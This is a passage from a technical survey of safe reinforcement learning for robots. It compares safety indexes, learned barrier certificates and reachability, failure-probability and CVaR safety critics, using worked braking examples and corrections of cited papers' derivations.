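Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot's safe speed grows roughly with the square root of its distance from the pillar. An index with n = ½ lets the permitted speed grow in the same way. With n = 2, the permitted speed grows with the square of the distance, and a k large enough to be safe at top speed is far too cautious at lower speeds. With k = 14.3, a robot moving at only 1 m/s would have to start slowing down 3.8 m from the pillar.

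The drawback of n = ½ is that, once φ is positive, the braking needed to stop φ from rising increases as the robot gets closer to the pillar. At 0.7 m and 1 m/s, no action is safe under the index with k = 0.35, although the robot could still stop in time. Such an index can keep a robot in the safe set but can't always return it there if it leaves.

SSAC's experiments use n = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.04. Ma and colleagues state that their parameters satisfy the rule in Safety Gym, but they do not say this about their driving task and list no separate parameters for it. The car in that task can brake at 3 m/s², so if distances are in metres, k = 1 satisfies the rule only for closing speeds up to about 1.3 m/s, even with d_min = 0. Traffic at a junction closes much faster, so the index was probably not valid in all the states the car met.

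### When the dynamics come from data

The rule above requires a_max and v_max. In their work on Gaussian processes, Zhao and colleagues choose k from recorded transitions instead. They use n = 1 and σ = 0, so the change in the index over one step is

φ(s') − φ(s) = (d − d') − k·(ḋ' − ḋ).

For φ to fall by at least η, k must therefore be at least

(η + distance lost in the step) / (gain in ḋ).

If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and brakes fully at 1.5 m/s², it loses 0.0925 m of distance in one step and ḋ rises by 0.15 m/s. With η = 0.05, k must be at least 0.95.

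At each point in the method's grid over the state space, an action is suitable if it raises ḋ by more than half the amount achievable everywhere. For this robot, any braking above 0.75 m/s² would be suitable. The recorded transitions also provide the numbers used to calculate k. The method subtracts an allowance from the gain in ḋ to account for grid spacing and model error. If that allowance were 0.05 m/s, the minimum k would rise from 0.95 to about 1.43. The method uses the largest minimum k across the grid, or 1 if that is larger.

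Their Theorem 6 states that if the grid is fine enough, every grid point has an action that meets the condition with some margin. Theorem 7 extends this to the states between grid points. Because the dynamics and the index cannot change faster than a known rate, the margin at a grid point also covers nearby states. So, with probability 1 − δ, every state has an action for which even the pessimistic estimate of the next index meets the condition.

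For the two-jointed robot arm, Zhao and colleagues started with a grid spacing of 0.5 and had to reduce it to 0.174 to make the grid fine enough. The rule gave k = 2.54. They then sampled 100 joint velocities at each of many arm positions. Many of these states had no safe action with an arbitrary k of 0.1, but all of them had one with k = 2.54.

The theorems require the system to have, in every state, some action that raises ḋ. Zhao and colleagues show that if a robot is approaching an obstacle and no action can reduce its closing speed, the distance shrinks, ḋ does not rise, and φ can't fall whatever the value of k. Changing the parameters can repair a faulty index, but no index of this form helps a system that has lost control of its speed, such as a car sliding on ice.

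### Initial and endless feasibility

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the real safety rule, such as never colliding, from the constraint that an algorithm imposes when it optimises the policy. For a safety index, the imposed constraint requires φ and φ0 to be at or below zero now and the next action to meet the safe action condition.

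A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the imposed constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if every sequence of permitted choices from there leads only to further initially feasible states. The endlessly feasible region is the set of all endlessly feasible states.

The robot with k = 1 and a_max = 1.5 m/s² can be in a state that is initially but not endlessly feasible. At 1.15 m from the pillar and 1 m/s, φ is −0.19. The gentlest permitted braking, about 0.25 m/s², brings φ almost exactly to zero at the next step. The robot is then 1.05 m away and moving at 0.975 m/s, and no action is permitted because even full braking would raise φ to 0.03.

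If the robot had braked fully from the start, φ would have stayed negative until the robot stopped. Yang and colleagues therefore define feasibility for policies as well as for states. Full braking is endlessly feasible in this state, while the gentlest permitted braking is not. The definition for states has to cover every permitted action because the reward determines which one the policy takes, and a reward for speed favours the gentle braking that leads to the dead end.

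If an index is valid wherever φ and φ0 are at or below zero, there are no dead ends, and the initially and endlessly feasible regions are the same. The index may still exclude states that are physically safe. Yang and colleagues define the maximum endlessly feasible region as the union of the endlessly feasible regions over all possible constraints, and prove that it contains exactly the states from which some policy can obey the real safety rule forever. Every other state is already unsafe or will become unsafe under any policy.

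Several indexes were compared in a simulation of emergency braking, with η = 0, d_min = 0 and braking of up to 10 m/s². With n = 2 and k = 5, the index breaks the implicit safe set rule at speeds above about 5 m/s, and the endlessly feasible region was smaller than the initially feasible one. With n = ½ and k = 0.23, the endlessly feasible region matched the maximum. At 5 m/s, the simulated car needs 1.5 m to stop, while the first index requires 5.0 m and the second 1.6 m.

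The same study trained a neural policy with the second index. After 10 training iterations, the policy met the imposed constraint in a large set of states but could keep meeting it in far fewer. The safe action condition allows φ to rise to zero in one step, so a fast car satisfies it until just before the boundary. After 10,000 iterations, the policy's endlessly feasible region was close to the maximum. With a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the margin shrinks, the two sets of states were nearly the same size throughout training.

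Yang and colleagues found the good parameters for a car with one obstacle and known brakes. They note that the safety index method provides no general way to find the maximum region. FAC-SIS, covered in the next section, instead adjusts the parameters during training.

### What η = 0 gives up

The proof of forward invariance works with η = 0, but it covers only systems that start in the safe set. A robot that starts with a positive φ can obey the condition at every step and still enter the forbidden zone, like the earlier robot that held φ at 0.13.

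Ma and colleagues define η as positive but set it to 0 in SSAC's experiments. The strict < sign in their condition still requires the index to fall at every step, but not by any minimum amount. An index could take the values 0.13, 0.115, 0.1075 and so on, with each fall half the previous one, and never drop below 0.10. They also write that a robot starting anywhere in the initial set converges to the safe set, and credit the proof to the 2021 paper on the implicit safe set algorithm, but that paper's theorem shows only that a robot already in the safe set stays there. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed as a limitation of their earlier rule that it doesn't guarantee a return to the safe set.

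In practice, robots may still often return to safety from an unsafe state. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues started a robot from the same unsafe state 20 times in Safety Gym, and it got back to a permitted distance within 100 steps each time. The theory did not guarantee this because their design rule sets η = 0.

The 2024 rule for real time steps restores the guarantee. It uses n = 1 and requires

(η0/Δt + v_max) / k ≤ a_max,

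where Δt is the length of a step and a_max is now the smaller of the robot's limits on braking and forward acceleration. (The printed rule omits the division by k, but the proof includes it.) With a top speed of 1 m/s, a_max = 1.5 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, an η0 of 0.05 raises the smallest k from 0.67 to 1. At 1 m/s the index then demands another 0.33 m of distance.

The required fall is η = η0·|cos α|, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. When the obstacle is directly to one side, braking hardly changes the distance, so the required fall is zero. The robot could then circle the obstacle forever with φ above zero. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues add a procedure for when φ is positive and cos α is close to zero. If the robot is slow, the procedure makes it change speed sharply. Otherwise, it makes the robot turn. Both actions must still meet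 the safe action condition. Together, the procedure and the new rule give an upper bound on the number of steps before φ reaches zero.

They also show why the length of the time step matters. In a simulation with steps of 0.01 s, they controlled a wheeled robot with actions chosen as if the steps were a thousand times shorter. The index fell at first but jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. When they checked the condition over the actual step length, the index fell steadily until it was below zero.

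SSAC could use a positive η without changing its networks, since η appears only in the labels for the index-change critic. The designer would have to recheck that the index is valid. For the robot with n = 2 and k = 2, requiring φ to fall by 0.05 in each 0.1 s step changes the braking inequality to k·a_max ≥ 2·d·v + 0.5. This lowers the highest speed at which a safe action always exists from about 1.02 to about 0.9 m/s.

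## Learning the safety index together with the policy

FAC-SIS starts from an index that may be faulty and adjusts σ, n and k while the policy trains. It uses the same kind of critic and multiplier network as SSAC but, unlike SSAC, doesn't need a valid index or the robot's braking and speed limits in advance.

### A loss for the index

Ma and colleagues score an index by how far the best policy found still breaks the safe action condition. The loss J(φ) is the average over states of max{F(s), 0}, where F(s) is again the amount by which the policy breaks the condition in s. If the index is valid, some policy meets the condition in every state, which makes J zero. If J is positive even under the best possible policy, at least one state has no action that meets the condition.

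Suppose the robot can brake at up to 1.5 m/s² and uses the index with n = 2, k = 1, σ = 0.04 and η = 0. At 1 m from the pillar and 1 m/s, even full braking leaves a violation of F = 0.026. Here F = 0.176 − 0.15k, so gradient descent raises k, and the violation disappears at about k = 1.18. Lowering n also reduces F in this state, but σ has no effect because it cancels out.

σ matters only where the condition reduces to φ(s') ≤ 0. There a larger σ always makes the condition harder to meet, so the loss can lower σ but never raise it. The effect of n depends on the distance, because the derivative of dⁿ with respect to n is dⁿ·ln d, which changes sign at 1 m. (Ma and colleagues' appendix uses n·dⁿ⁻¹, the derivative with respect to d, so its explanation of how n should move is unreliable.)

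### One function for the policy, the multipliers and the index

Ma and colleagues don't train the index on J directly. They use the Lagrangian that already trains the policy and the multipliers,

L'(π, λ, φ) = E[−V(s) + λ(s)·F(s)],

and cap the multipliers at λ_max, which must be larger than any multiplier that settles at a finite value.

Once the policy and multipliers have converged, λ(s)·F(s) is zero in every state that has a safe action, by complementary slackness. In a state without one, F stays positive, λ climbs to the cap, and the product is λ_max·F(s). Averaging over all states gives

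L' = λ_max·J(φ) + Δ, with Δ = −E[V(s)].

With a cap of 10, the faulty state above contributes 0.26 before averaging.

Ma and colleagues treat Δ as a constant and conclude that the index with the lowest L' also has the lowest J. But the identity holds only if the policy is the best for each index, and changing the index can change that policy's return. If two indexes are valid, J is zero for both, but L' is lower for the one that allows a higher return.

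The full problem is

min over φ, max over λ, min over π, of L'(π, λ, φ).

The policy lowers L' for the current multipliers and index, the multipliers raise it, and the index lowers it. FAC-SIS updates the policy every 3 gradient steps, the multiplier network every 12 and the index every 24. The convergence proof assumes that the index changes far more slowly than the multipliers. Judging by the learning rates, the index starts at about 0.8 times their speed per gradient step and slows to a tenth of their speed by the end of training. Early in training, the index is therefore updated before the multipliers have settled.

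### Which states change the index

The gradient for the index parameters is the batch average of λ(s)·∇F(s). In the faulty state, with λ at a cap of 10, the contribution to the gradient for k has a magnitude of 1.5. For a robot with stronger brakes that is exactly at its limit of 1.74 m/s², with λ = 0.46, the magnitude is 0.08, so the faulty state contributes almost 19 times as much.

That is useful when the index is at fault, but λ also reaches the cap in some states where no index can prevent a collision. A robot 1 m from the pillar and approaching at 2 m/s needs 1.33 m to stop, so it will hit the pillar whatever it does. Full braking still violates the condition by 0.198, and the loss keeps raising k until it reaches 2.32. With this higher k, a robot approaching at 1 m/s has to start slowing down 1.57 m from the pillar instead of 1.06 m.

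The loss also contains no term for the distance rule. A sufficiently negative σ would make φ negative in every state the robot visits, so every action would pass and J would be zero. The formula for the index prevents this as long as σ stays at or above zero.

### Relabelling old transitions

When the index changes, so do the index-change critic's labels. For full braking at 1 m and 1 m/s, the label is 0.026 with k = 1 and −0.124 with k = 2. If the replay buffer stored the old label, the critic would keep classifying an action that is now safe as unsafe. The buffer should therefore store the states, and training should compute each label from them using the current σ, n and k, which takes only arithmetic. The network still needs time to learn the new labels, which is another reason to change the index slowly.

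Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) follow the same practice in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but they learn a neural barrier function instead of three parameters. They keep the visited state-action pairs and re-evaluate them with the current barrier and a learned dynamics model.

A second mismatch remains after relabelling. J is defined using the next state under the best policy, but a stored next state came from whatever policy was acting at the time. Suppose the robot once coasted at 1 m and 1 m/s. That transition violates the condition by 0.19 and pushes n down, even if braking would have been safe. A multiplier near zero or using only recent transitions would suppress this error. The critic can't replace the stored state here because, although it predicts F for a new action, its prediction isn't an explicit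 function of σ, n and k and so can't be differentiated with respect to them.

### Tests of FAC-SIS

Ma and colleagues ran FAC-SIS in six Safety Gym environments with five random seeds each. It was the only method in their main comparison to reach zero violations of the distance rule in all six. CPO and two scalar Lagrangian methods, with their cost limits set to zero, never reached zero violations, and FAC with a hand-made index failed to do so in the environments with larger obstacles. FAC-SIS earned comparable reward in the tasks where the robot pushes a box, but less in the tasks where it only has to reach a goal.

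They also counted violations of the safe action condition, this time including an index that satisfies the design rule of Zhao and colleagues. Violations came close to zero with both that index and FAC-SIS. With φ0 and the hand-made index, they continued after the policy had converged. FAC-SIS therefore matched the design rule here without being given the robot's limits.

In a simpler simulation, a robot had to pass one hazard on its way to a goal. Ma and colleagues ran 100 trajectories per index and counted a trajectory as successful if the robot stayed out of the hazard and always had a safe action.

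| Index | σ | n | k | Successful runs | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Hand-made | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 3.528 |
| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.782 | 99% | 3.378 |
| Known to be valid | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 3.456 |

Only φ0 led the robot into the hazard. The hand-made index failed 30 times because the robot reached a state with no safe action, but the robot did not break the distance rule in any of those runs.

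The hand-made index differs from the valid one only in its larger safety margin σ, which makes φ positive farther from the obstacle, where lowering φ takes more braking. For the robot that can brake at 1.5 m/s², the index is valid up to 0.78 m/s with σ = 0.04 but only up to 0.71 m/s with σ = 0.3. The learned parameters raise this limit to about 1.0 m/s, mostly because n is smaller. At 1 m/s, they require a distance of 1.11 m, close to the 1.06 m required by the valid index.

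FAC-SIS's initial index had succeeded in 85% of runs with a tracking error of 2.974, so learning made the index more reliable but tracking less accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that the 1% of runs that still failed did so because the states in this simulation differed from those in training. The method has this limit because it tunes the index only for the states that the policy visits, whereas the design rule covers every state. When Ma and colleagues searched a grid for states without a safe action, the states they found overlapped very little with the visited ones.

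The last test used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method that finds the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid the hazard forever. Ma and colleagues compared this set with the region where φ ≤ 0 for three headings of the robot. For the hand-made index, the region included inevitably unsafe states. For the learned index, it contained no such states because it lay inside the largest safe set. It didn't fill that set, which they attribute partly to the index having only three parameters. The comparison doesn't prove that the learned index's region is forward invariant, since a robot could leave it and still be inside the largest safe set.

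### A valid index can be too cautious

J is zero for every valid index, however cautious. Training on J would therefore not change the index with n = 2 and k = 14.3, although that index is far too cautious at low speeds.

In *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed magnitude regularization as a remedy. They argue that the reward can't correct the index, because the reward appears in the objective and the index appears only in the constraint. This is true for a fixed policy. But a finite multiplier measures how much return a looser constraint would allow, so the gradient λ(s)·∇F(s) already moves the index somewhat toward one that sacrifices less return. This effect is weak compared with that of the capped multipliers, and it disappears if the multipliers are inaccurate.

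Their algorithm, SafeMR, moves σ inside the power, so the index is (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ, and adds a penalty on its size to the loss:

a·(σ + d_min)ⁿ + b·k, with a and b positive.

In a simulation of one aircraft avoiding another, SafeMR marked a smaller region as unsafe than FAC-SIS did, and that region still covered all the truly unsafe states. A hand-made index missed some of them. In four Safety Gym environments, SafeMR had no violations after training and earned more reward than the best of the other safe methods.

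| Environment | SafeMR's return | Best other safe method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, small pillars | 10.03 | 9.29 | 8% |
| Goal, large pillars | 8.80 | 6.92 | 27% |
| Push, small hazards | 1.64 | 1.02 | 61% |
| Push, large hazards | 1.20 | 0.87 | 38% |

(The paper prints 10.2% for the first gain, which doesn't match its own returns.)

The penalty doesn't always act as Zheng and colleagues describe. They write that the index grows with n, but when σ + d_min is below 1, a larger n makes (σ + d_min)ⁿ smaller, so the penalty favours a larger n. Their results fit this, as the learned n rose from 2.08 to 2.19 when they raised a from 0.35 to 0.45. Raising b, the weight on k, should have lowered k, but k rose slightly, from 0.835 to 0.882.

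A more serious concern is that the penalty pushes k down at a constant rate, which is 0.15 when b = 0.15. A faulty state like the earlier one, with λ at 10, pushes k up at 1.5, so about 10% of the batch would have to be faulty to keep k from falling. With λ at a cap of 100, 1% would be enough. All three indexes that Zheng and colleagues list satisfy the design rule, so the problem did not show up there. They concede that the convergence analysis of FAC-SIS no longer applies.

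*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) avoids this trade-off by first driving all violations of the barrier conditions to zero and only then enlarging the safe set. The first step alone can return an empty safe set, an extreme case in which the certificate is valid but useless because it covers no states.

### Learned barrier certificates

A neural network can represent safe sets that three parameters can't, but it has no built-in formula to keep it honest about the safety rule. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, build the rule into the network's output. Their certificate is

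h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s),

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), and B is near 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever f learns, h is about 0.31 at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Training only has to ensure that the policy never moves from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0.

FAC-SIS averages violations over visited states, so a violation in one state in 1,000 hardly affects its loss. Luo and Ma instead search for the worst states in the certified region and train on those. They predict next states with an ensemble of learned dynamics models and require every model's prediction to stay in the region. To keep the region from shrinking, they penalise the new certificate wherever it is lower than the previous one. During exploration, the robot tries noisy actions that every model predicts will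 keep it in the region, and otherwise follows the certified policy.

Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, had no safety violations even during training on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with four runs per task, while the other methods had many. However, CRABS needed a safe policy to start from, and the tasks had only two to four state variables. Soft actor-critic got more reward than CRABS on the two cart-pole tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-made one, violations returned and rewards fell. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the search may miss the worst state and the ensemble's error estimate may be wrong.

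In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues train a barrier certificate without a dynamics model. They use transitions that the policy collects and check that the certificate stays valid over several steps instead of one. They report near-zero violations in robot navigation and simulated driving.

The barrier can also come from the policy itself. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) define it as the worst value of the safety function that the current policy will reach from a given state. This value can't rise along the policy's own path, because each step leaves fewer future states to consider. The exact function therefore always has a safe action inside its safe set, so the learning problem is to estimate it accurately. In simulations with three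 agents, the method kept nearly all of them safe using the same settings in every environment. Using the plain safety function as the barrier lowered the safety rate by roughly 15% in the task where they tried it. Training the barrier requires extra runs without action noise, which doubles the data the method collects.

Kaypak and colleagues train their barrier with separate losses for safe states, unsafe states and the barrier condition. The safe-state loss discourages a barrier that rejects every state, much as magnitude regularisation does. A planner then discards action sequences that break the condition. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the condition also holds on the real system if the predicted margin is at least a bound on the model's error times the barrier's greatest sensitivity to the state. This guarantee requires a known error bound, which training alone doesn't provide.

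For systems with known equations, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the training loss over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. A zero loss in FAC-SIS shows only that the sampled states had no violations. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this lack of proof after training, with a monitor that checks for statistical evidence that the learned certificate no longer fits the running system's behaviour.

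## Critics that predict danger over many steps

SSAC's critic can predict just one step ahead because the designer has already made the safety index account for future danger. Other methods start from the plain safety rule, such as staying at least 0.3 m from a pillar, and train a critic to predict danger over many steps under the current policy.

### Three recursions

As before, a cost critic adds up a cost c(s) of 0 or 1, so it satisfies

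Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ · Q(s', a'),

where a' is the policy's next action (with an average over outcomes if they are random). *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this sum is zero exactly when the policy never breaks the rule.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, count only the first failure. In their algorithm, SQRL, a failure such as a fall ends the episode, and the critic satisfies

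Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · Q(s', a').

With γ = 1, this value would be the probability that the policy eventually fails. With a smaller γ, a failure that is certain to happen in N steps has the value γ^N. Yang and colleagues call this the constraint decay function when the dynamics are deterministic.

The third approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the numerical method that served as a check on FAC-SIS's learned index. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a maximum:

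Q(s, a) = max{φ0(s), Q(s', a')}.

This is the highest value that φ0 will reach, so if it is zero or less, the policy never breaks the rule. Yu and colleagues use this critic in the actor's loss in place of SSAC's Q_c and weight it with a multiplier network.

Suppose the robot is 1 m from the pillar and approaching at 1 m/s. It can either brake at 2 m/s² until it stops, or coast. If it coasts, it first breaks the distance rule at step 8 and touches the pillar at step 10, which ends the run. The table uses γ = 0.99 for the first two critics and no discount for the reachability value.

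| Critic | Coasting | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.74 | 0 |
| Failure probability | 0.92 | 0 |
| Reachability value | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| SSAC's index-change critic | 0.19 | −0.028 |

The reachability value of −0.45 also measures the safety margin, because the robot stops 0.45 m outside the forbidden zone. The cost and failure-probability critics give 0 for every safe run, even one that stops a centimetre outside the zone. Their correct values can't be negative, so with a limit of zero, any upward error makes a safe state look unsafe.

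### How soon each critic has a signal

When the robot first coasts into the pillar, the 0/1 cost stays at 0 until step 8. Suppose a cost critic starts at zero everywhere and training updates every transition in the run once per sweep, using the values from the previous sweep. The first sweep raises the value at step 8, the second raises it at step 7, and the starting state's value doesn't change until the ninth. Real training takes far more updates because it uses random batches and slowly updated targets.

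A reachability critic has a graded signal from the start. If its values begin at φ0, the value of the starting state rises from −0.7 to −0.6 in the first sweep and to −0.5 in the second, but takes eight sweeps to become positive. The critic can also learn from near misses, which a 0/1 cost treats the same as any other safe run.

SSAC's critic gets a label of 0.19 from the first transition, when the robot is still 0.9 m from the pillar. It also avoids the errors that bootstrapping passes back from one state to another. If each fit can be wrong by up to ε, these errors can add up to ε/(1 − γ) in a discounted recursion, or 100ε when γ = 0.99. The total is often smaller than this worst case because errors partly cancel, but a one-step critic's error always stays within ε.

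### How the current policy affects the prediction

Early in training, the policy may only coast. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² for one step and then follows this policy, it breaks the rule at step 9 instead of step 8. The failure-probability critic's value drops only from 0.923 to 0.914. The undiscounted reachability value is 0.30 either way, because the robot still hits the pillar. These critics therefore give the actor little or no training signal to brake. SSAC's critic does not depend on later actions, so its output still drops below zero when the robot brakes.

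Old data can cause the same problem after the policy has improved. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on the whole history becomes too pessimistic, because early policies sometimes followed a cautious action with reckless ones. SQRL therefore trains its critic on a smaller store of recent runs, in which the critic has already screened the actions.

The robot first practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator. It then learns the real task while the critic rejects actions whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold. If every sampled action is rejected, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted probability.

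Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in simulation. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third of the rate for soft actor-critic without the safety critic. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL but did better at the task with plain soft actor-critic.

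SQRL's safety proof assumes an exact critic and practice data that cover everything the robot later meets. It also assumes that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. This last assumption is false for a car that is certain to crash, because the car eventually reaches a state where every action leads directly to the crash.

A reachability critic doesn't depend on the policy if it replaces Q(s', a') with the lowest value over all next actions. Its safe set is then the largest possible. But Yu and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way always takes the safest action, even far from danger. They evaluate the current policy instead, so that one policy can pursue both reward and safety.

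### How discounting blurs the boundary

The undiscounted reachability recursion has many wrong solutions. If a critic outputs 5 in every state and φ0 never exceeds 5, each update returns 5 and training never corrects it. Yu and colleagues therefore use the target

(1 − γ) · φ0(s) + γ · max{φ0(s), Q(s', a')}.

This has a unique solution, but it mixes the current value of φ0 into the prediction. The result never exceeds the true worst value and is usually lower while the robot approaches danger, so states that lead to a violation can appear safe.

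With γ = 0.9, the coasting robot's value at 1 m is about −0.11, although it will hit the pillar in one second. The value doesn't become positive until the robot is 0.8 m away. With γ = 0.99, the value at 1 m is about 0.25, which correctly indicates danger. But if the robot brakes so gently that it stops 1 cm inside the forbidden zone, its value at the start is still about −0.03.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true reachability value. But raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the worst-case bootstrapping error from 10ε to 100ε.

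For the critics with a 0/1 cost, discounting makes distant failures hard to distinguish from safety, although it doesn't change which states have a value of exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.1, SQRL would accept an action that is certain to cause a failure 230 steps later if γ = 0.99, or 22 steps later if γ = 0.9. A discounted value also can't separate distance from probability. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure in 100 steps has almost the same value as a 37% chance of immediate failure.

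### How large a safe set each critic can represent

A safety index can represent only the shapes that its formula allows. Yang and colleagues show that exact cost, failure-probability and reachability critics can all recover the largest safe set. But a neural network only approximates these critics, so the robot may leave the set that the network marks as safe.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes finding the largest safe set as the main challenge for these methods. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a simple system, a point mass with limited acceleration that had to keep its position and speed within bounds. Their learned safe set closely matched the largest one, which they had computed numerically, while a planner with a barrier function had a smaller set.

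Another experiment used a simulated drone that had to follow a circular path while staying between heights of 0.5 m and 1.5 m. All the methods used soft actor-critic. The reachability version had no violations after training and tracked the path closely within these limits. The barrier version was also safe, but it mostly flew back and forth horizontally. The safety-index version flew above the upper limit.

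This comparison says little about safety indexes in general, because Yu and colleagues used hand-picked parameters. Their formula was

φ = σ − (−φ0)ⁿ + k · φ̇0,

which has a flaw when n is even. With n = 2 and σ = 0.04, a drone hovering 0.3 m above the upper limit has φ = −0.05 and so counts as safe. The usual collision index avoids this because it raises the distance itself to a power, and distance is never negative.

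In Safety Gym, the reachability version of PPO had the fewest violations after training, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the index and barrier versions. It had more violations early in training because it explored the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside.

Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for a simulated unicycle steering around an obstacle. A learned reachability value gave a much larger safe region than hand-designed barriers did, and that region was close to the one found by a planner that checked many future steps.

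A maximum is less useful after the worst violation because it doesn't depend on whether the robot recovers. If the robot is at rest 0.2 m from the pillar, its undiscounted reachability value is 0.1 whether it backs away or stays there forever. With γ = 0.99, a cost critic's value is 4.9 if the robot leaves the zone after five unsafe steps and 100 if it never leaves. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the discounted sum of costs for this reason, and proves under some assumptions that its policy returns to the safe set whenever possible.

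### When failure is only a matter of time

If a robot has even a small chance of failing at every step, its chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state. An exact, undiscounted failure-probability critic would then output 1 everywhere. *EigenSafe* instead asks how quickly the chance of having stayed safe declines. Its safety Q-function ψ satisfies

ν · ψ(s, a) = E[ψ(s', a')],

where ψ is zero after a failure. The right-hand side defines a linear operator, a rule that turns one function of states and actions into another. ψ is the operator's dominant eigenfunction, which the operator only rescales, and ν is the corresponding eigenvalue, the largest one. Over a long time t, the probability of having stayed safe is roughly proportional to ψ(s, a) · ν^t.

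Suppose a robot is either far from a pillar or near it, and its policy is fixed. From the far state, it stays far with probability 0.9 and moves near with probability 0.1. From the near state, it moves far with probability 0.5, stays near with probability 0.4 and collides with probability 0.1. Here ν is about 0.985, so the chance that the robot has not collided eventually falls by about 1.5% per step. If the far state's value is scaled to 1, the near state's value is 0.854. In the long run, a robot that starts near the pillar is about 85% as likely to have avoided a collision as one that starts far away.

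One can find these numbers by setting both states' values to 1, then repeatedly applying the operator and rescaling. The near state's value falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.869, then 0.859, and approaches 0.854. *EigenSafe* trains a network with a loss based on this procedure, without a discount factor. Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the equation, so the loss has more than one solution, and the evidence that the network finds the right one is empirical.

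To limit risk, the policy must satisfy E[ψ(s', a')] ≥ ν0 · ψ(s, a), with ν0 very close to 1. This has the same form as a control barrier condition, but the barrier is learned and the condition applies to an average.

*EigenSafe* reports a better balance of reward and safety than three other methods in four simulated tasks, including running without dropping a ball from a plate. The other methods included the algorithm from *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

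In a second experiment, a real robot arm had to pour almonds into a pan. The critic learned from 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations, then ranked 50 actions proposed by an imitation policy. Taking the action ranked tenth worked best and beat a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. The top-ranked action did worse, probably because it was often unlike anything in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials. *EigenSafe* also reports that its critic needs examples of failure and may overestimate safety early in online training.

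### Learning the distribution of costs

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still fail badly in a few episodes. If 95 episodes cost 10 each and five cost 200 each, the average is 19.5, which meets a limit of 25. The average of the worst 5%, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 200. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits this tail average. Its cost critic uses quantile regression to learn the distribution of total discounted cost.

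The Lagrange multiplier is updated from the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's predictions, so a critic that underestimates danger can't keep the multiplier too low. The critic's errors still affect the policy gradient. An error of δ in the quantiles can cause an error of up to δ/√ε in the average of the worst fraction ε of outcomes, or about 4.5δ for the worst 5%.

Across ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, their method had the lowest average cost in seven, including one tie, and stayed below the limit in all ten. The advantage was clearest in tasks with a speed limit. In PointCircle, a navigation task, a scalar Lagrangian method had a higher return (69.6 against 46.7) and a lower cost (4.0 against 19.2).

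The method also changes how the reward critics learn, so these results don't isolate the effect of the cost distribution. Keswani and colleagues tested that effect more directly in an ablation. When they constrained the mean cost instead of the tail, costs often rose to or above the limit, while focusing on the tail lowered costs with similar returns. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a cost limit of 0.1, none of the methods they tested met the limit.

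### Choosing a critic

| Critic | Needs a designed index | Depends on the current policy | Bootstraps | Safe set it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-change | Yes | No | No | Limited by the index formula |
| Cost | No | Yes | Yes | Largest possible, in theory |
| Failure probability | No | Yes | Yes | Largest possible, in theory |
| Reachability | No, but works best with a graded rule | Yes | Yes | Largest possible as γ approaches 1 |

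The index-change critic is the natural choice when the robot can measure distance and closing speed and the designer knows its braking limits.

A reachability critic suits problems where distance to the limit is easy to measure but a good index is hard to design. The point-mass and unicycle results support using one when a large safe set matters. Xue and colleagues use reachability analysis to learn from recorded data and call it one of the most widely used approaches to hard safety constraints.

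If the designer knows the brakes, the two approaches can be combined. For a robot that always brakes fully while heading straight for an obstacle, the reachability value before it stops is

d_min − d + v²/(2 · a_max),

where v is the closing speed. This formula could itself serve as a safety index for a one-step critic, with no need to learn the long-term value.

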